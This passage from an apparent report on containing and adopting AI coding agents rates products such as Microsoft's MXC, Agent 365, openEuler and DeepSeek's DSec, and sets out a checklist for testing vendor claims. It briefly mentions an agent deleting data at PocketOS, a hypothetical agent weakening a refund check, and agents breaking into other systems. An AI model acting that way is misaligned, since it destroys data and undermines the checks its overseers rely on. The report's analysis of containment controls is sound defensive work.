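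Like any filter on addresses, the card can't tell a harmless request from a harmful one to the same encrypted service. A rule that allowed connections to PocketOS's cloud provider would have let the deletion through, and encrypted memory and attestation wouldn't have stopped it either. Similarly, this hardware can work perfectly while the coding agent submits a change that weakens the check on large refunds. Preventing that depends on narrow permissions and a colleague who reads the proposal.

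## Judging how far these designs have been adopted

The company can rent the hardware for its 10,000 repairs today. Some of the software to control them is also on sale, but other parts exist only as a preview, a conference announcement or a research paper. Vendors and reporters often describe all of this in the present tense, so a company can easily plan around a feature that nobody can use yet.

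### A scale for adoption

| Stage | What it means | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A paper or design document describes the system | The paper, and a prototype if one exists |
| Announced | A company promises to offer it | A dated statement from the company |
| Preview | Outsiders can try it, but the company may still change it | A report from an outsider who has run it |
| Generally available | Customers can use it with normal support | Release notes, and a customer who has it working |
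| On by default | It works unless somebody turns it off | A fresh installation |
| In production | An organisation depends on it for real work | A named organisation, with the kind and amount of work |
| Shown to bring results | It improves safety, cost or output | A comparison with similar work done without it |

Products don't always go through these stages in order. GitHub's command-line agent was already using MXC in June 2026, when MXC was an early preview, and a generally available product may have hardly any users.

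| System | Stage in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticOS and AgentKernel | Proposed | Papers without performance measurements |
| AIOS | Research software that anyone can download | Its developers' experiments |
| openEuler's agent infrastructure | Announced, with some working components | openEuler's own tests |
| Windows agent workspace | Preview and off by default when last reported, in late 2025 | Microsoft's documentation and an outside trial |
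| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental | Microsoft's October release |
| MXC process, session and WSL containers | Generally available | The same release, and several agents that support MXC |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available | Microsoft's statement in June |
| Claude Code's auto mode | On by default for new sessions on several paid plans, with some measured results | Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers |
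| DeepSeek's DSec | In production at one company | The platform's own developers |
| Firecracker | In production | AWS's use of it in its cloud |

Auto mode has the best evidence of results, although Anthropic tested its own product and measured only whether commands were blocked. Firecracker has a longer record, but much of it comes from short cloud functions that AWS ran before coding agents were common.

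### Windows from late 2025 to November 2026

In November 2025, outside testers received the setting for the agent accounts and workspace that Microsoft had announced in October. Windows Latest, a news site, found it in an early preview build open only to members of Microsoft's Insider programme in the Dev and Beta channels, so ordinary users would not have come across it. The site's article first reports that the workspace did not work yet, but later describes Windows creating one after the author turned the setting on.

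Microsoft also had agent connectors in preview. It described a proxy between apps and MCP servers that would handle consent and keep audit records. The default policy would require each server to meet a minimum security standard.

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced that a preview of MXC would follow shortly after its Build conference. On 7 July, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) described MXC as an early preview. It included process and session isolation, and the WSL and micro-VM options were planned. Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October, about four months after the announcement. That is quick for a security component, and users have had little time to find its weaknesses.

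Microsoft's Ignite conference in November dealt more with managing agents than with containing them. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) lists wider identity, governance and cost controls, along with Windows Server 2028. Microsoft also presented new Copilot features that would move and rename a user's files on request.

Reports differed on whether anyone could use those abilities. Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha 'mãos' no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro* (2026) described Copilot as starting to act directly on the computer. Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* (2026) reported that some of the Ignite features were available but that Copilot's local actions were still to come. In October, Microsoft expected to begin releasing Copilot's local features "in the coming months", which fits the second account better.

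### Which agents support MXC

An agent doesn't benefit from MXC until its developer integrates MXC. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists the products that supported MXC at its October release and those expected to support it later. Readers can check some earlier promises by comparing Microsoft's June announcement with that list.

| Product | Position in June | Position in October |
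|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Its command-line agent used MXC | Supported |
| OpenClaw | Used MXC on Windows | Supported |
| Nvidia OpenShell | Built on MXC for Windows | Supported |
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI was exploring it with Microsoft | Supported |
| Hermes Agent | Integration planned | Upcoming |
| Manus | Named as a partner | Upcoming |
| Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI | Not among the named partners | Supported |
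| Claude Code, Perplexity, Box, Egnyte, Heidi Health, Raycast and Simular | Not among the named partners | Upcoming |

In June, Microsoft named OpenClaw, Nvidia, OpenAI, Hermes and Manus as outside partners. By October the first three had products that supported MXC, while Hermes and Manus did not. It is unclear whether those two, Claude Code or the other upcoming products added support by December. Millward gives no dates for them, so a lack of support by then would not mean a missed deadline.

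A developer who wants MXC for the date repair can therefore choose Codex or GitHub Copilot. Someone who prefers Claude Code can check its release notes for MXC and use Anthropic's own sandbox in the meantime.

Endorsements are weaker evidence of adoption than integrations. At the October event, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that MXC would revolutionise how developers build and deploy agents. Nvidia's OpenShell depends on MXC on Windows. This gives Nvidia a reason to praise MXC, but it also shows that the company has committed some engineering work.

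### Fifty million agents

The largest adoption figure from Ignite was Microsoft's count of more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Infobae (2026) quotes the company's statement, which does not define "agent". Dinheiro Vivo describes the agents as registered on the platform, which does not show that they are working.

According to Reworked (2025), Agent 365 covers agents that customers build in Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio, as well as open-source agents and agents from partners. MSDynamicsWorld also lists Microsoft's own pre-built agents. At Ignite, Microsoft promoted Agent 365's ability to find agents that IT departments had not been managing.

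The total could therefore include agents that came with a subscription but nobody has opened, trials that employees abandoned after an afternoon, and agents that only answer questions about a set of documents. None of these resembles a coding agent that edits files and runs commands.

The company with 10,000 repairs could report very different totals, depending on what it counted:

| Unit | Count |
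|---|---|
| Coding-agent products | 1 |
| Installations, if 200 developers use the product | 200 |
| Identities, if each repair has its own | 10,000 |

Under the last definition, 5,000 such companies would account for all 50 million agents. The total would also rise if each company adopted the safer practice of giving every repair its own identity, even though the agents would do no more work.

Reworked reports that in October 2025 Microsoft claimed customers had built more than 3 million agents with SharePoint and Copilot Studio. The Agent 365 figure, from a year later, is nearly seventeen times as large, but it also includes agents from other sources. Some of the apparent growth must come from this broader count, and the two totals alone can't show how much.

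A more useful figure would be the number of agents that completed a task in the past month and had permission to change something. To judge safety, it would also help to know how many of those agents ran under their own identity and within enforced limits.

Microsoft's customer examples don't fill this gap. NexPanamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026) reports that Volkswagen is equipping more than 330,000 employees with Copilot, and that Estée Lauder has extended it to more than 14,000. These are large commitments to an assistant, but an employee can use Copilot to summarise meetings without ever letting an agent act. NexPanamá also reports that the bank BNY completed what it describes as the first trade in US Treasury bonds by agents, but a single trade doesn't show that the bank regularly trades this way.

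### What firms report about use and profit

Surveying firms about their use of agents avoids some of the problems of counting entries in one vendor's registry. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was unchanged at 37%.

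The first figure is good evidence that large firms are moving beyond small trials. But it depends on what respondents understood by "scaling", since a firm with 20 agents and one with 20,000 might both answer yes. It also doesn't represent small firms, which often have fewer people to set up and supervise agents.

Use of agents has grown, but the share of firms reporting an effect on profit has stayed flat. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a firm that reported a small effect last year and a large one this year would leave it unchanged. Firms that started recently may also still be paying for integration and training. However, if agents were quickly improving profits at firms that had just begun to scale them, the share should probably have risen by now.

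According to Dinheiro Vivo, the challenge for companies at Ignite is now to justify their spending on agents, not just to experiment with them. Microsoft's answer is Agent 365 Business Analytics, which according to NexPanamá measures agents' costs, their success rates and the hours of work they assist. Costs and success rates should be helpful, but the hours could mislead, because an agent might assist with a date repair for an hour and produce a change that the reviewer rejects.

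McKinsey's figures measure the spread of agents, not of the controls on them, so the 40% could include a firm that runs thousands of coding agents under its developers' own accounts.

### Resistance from users and security teams

The best-known public objection to agents in Windows came in November 2025, after Pavan Davuluri, who leads Windows at Microsoft, posted that Windows was becoming an agentic operating system. According to Windows Latest, many users criticised the post, and Davuluri closed the replies, which provoked more criticism.

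The replies show that some of the users most interested in Windows didn't want what Microsoft was promoting. They can't show how many Windows users oppose agents, because people who reply to an executive's post are not a representative sample. Davuluri answered that Microsoft cared deeply about developers and knew it had work to do on everyday usability, such as inconsistent dialog boxes. This addressed the complaint that Microsoft was neglecting the basics, but Davuluri didn't offer to drop the plan for agents.

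Windows Latest called the agent workspace a potential security disaster. It pointed out that the workspace could read and write in personal folders by default, whereas Windows Sandbox, an older feature that runs programs in a disposable virtual machine, has no access to the user's files and deletes everything when it closes. It also noted that Microsoft warned of the risks in its own documentation.

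Later preview builds added consent requests, and MXC then introduced narrower limits. Microsoft also plans to make the new connection between Copilot and Windows Search opt-in. These changes address some of the objections, but the criticism may not have caused them, because Microsoft had promised finer controls before the November post.

Nadella has also moved the label to Copilot. Microsoft hasn't scaled back its plans for Windows, since Copilot is gaining the ability to read local context and act on local files.

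Much of what is known about why security teams delay comes from companies that sell them a solution. In *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft describes customers who feel they must either give agents unrestricted access or block them and lose the benefit. Blocking is reasonable in that position, and teams are likely to keep doing it until they can set their own limits on agents. In October, the Intune policies that would let administrators set those limits for MXC were not yet available.

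Millward suggests that several publicised cases of agents breaking into other systems have added to users' worries. He also quotes Peter Rodenhauser, president of the IT services company Corsica Technologies. Corsica's medium-sized clients rely on IT services companies to tell them how far they can safely go with AI, and Corsica has helped them prepare for a growing number of cyber incidents. A firm without its own security specialists may be waiting simply because nobody has yet checked what an agent could reach.

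In May, the Australian Signals Directorate warned in official guidance that compromised agents can look legitimate in the logs. Containment alone does not solve this problem, so a team could accept MXC's file and network limits and still delay adopting it until its logs separate the agent's actions from the user's.

### Adoption in China

The clearest case of production use in China is DeepSeek's DSec. The evidence comes from the people who built and operate the platform, who should know how it is used. But DeepSeek trains its own models and has specialist engineers, so its experience doesn't show that an ordinary Chinese company could run, or would need, anything similar.

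openEuler is aiming at a wider market. Its plans for agents, which It's FOSS described during the project's November 2026 summit, have two main layers. One, called Agent Kernel, supplies low-level system functions. The other, Agent Service, offers sandboxes, memory, session management and a gateway for tools. openEuler also plans databases that an agent can branch, change and roll back, much as BranchFS does with files.

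Several parts of the system already exist as open-source software, including StratoVirt for lightweight virtual machines and the openGauss database, which makes the plan more credible than a design on paper. However, the description names no organisation that runs the whole system and presents it as a direction openEuler is exploring. It reports a density of "more than 2,000 sandboxes" as one test result but doesn't give the size or number of the machines.

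openEuler's Linux distribution already has many users in China, and those users may find it easier to adopt the agent layer than to install a separate product. But an installation of the distribution is not evidence that anyone uses it to run agents. A buyer should ask openEuler how many customers have turned on the agent services, not how many have installed the operating system.

Tencent's involvement, through the researchers behind *AgenticOS*, is evidence of interest and not of deployment.

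On phones, an assistant has to work with other companies' apps. In December 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a technical preview of a phone whose assistant could read the screen and operate apps for the user. Some users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate it.

That phone belongs at the preview stage. The dispute over WeChat also shows that a phone maker can't get such an assistant widely adopted on its own. Signal had asked for app developers to have a say over agents, and WeChat, a very popular app, seems to have had one in practice. An assistant that can't use WeChat is much less useful in China, so phone makers may need agreements with the largest app companies before such assistants become ordinary products.

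### Checking a vendor's claim

NexPanamá reported from Ignite that Windows had integrated agent containment through MXC, identity support through Entra, and Agent 365 policies on each device. The company with the invoicing program could check whether all three were ready for its developers' laptops rather than infer it from this report.

1. Split the claim into parts that may have different release dates. Here they are containment, identity and central policies.
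2. Find the vendor's own status for each part. Microsoft was fairly clear in its list of Build announcements, which marked features as generally available, in public preview or in experimental preview. MXC's main containers have been generally available since October. The status of Agent 365 is less clear, because Microsoft wrote in one June post both that its controls "will be used" to apply MXC's limits and that it "now provides" native integration.
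3. Compare the claim with earlier dates. Windows Mode's *Build 2026* (2026) reported that Agent 365 would integrate with MXC in July. In October, Microsoft was still promising to extend Agent 365's controls to local agents "soon", so that part was more than two months late.
4. Look for instructions that an administrator can follow. Microsoft published a guide to governing local agents with Intune during Ignite, which suggests that at least some of the policies had arrived. Its documentation for agents in the user's own session still put Entra's help with telling agents and people apart in the future.
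5. Try the feature on one laptop. An administrator could block a harmless test folder, have a supported agent try to open it, and confirm that Windows refuses. The administrator should also check that the developer can't remove the policy and that the log names the agent.
6. Ask for a customer that uses all three parts, how many devices it covers and what has improved. The 50 million agents in Agent 365 don't answer this, because an agent can be in the registry while it runs on a laptop without any limits.

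On this evidence, the company could plan around MXC's containers now. It should rely on the central policies only if the laptop test succeeds. It should not yet count on Entra to tell a coding agent from the developer whose session it shares.
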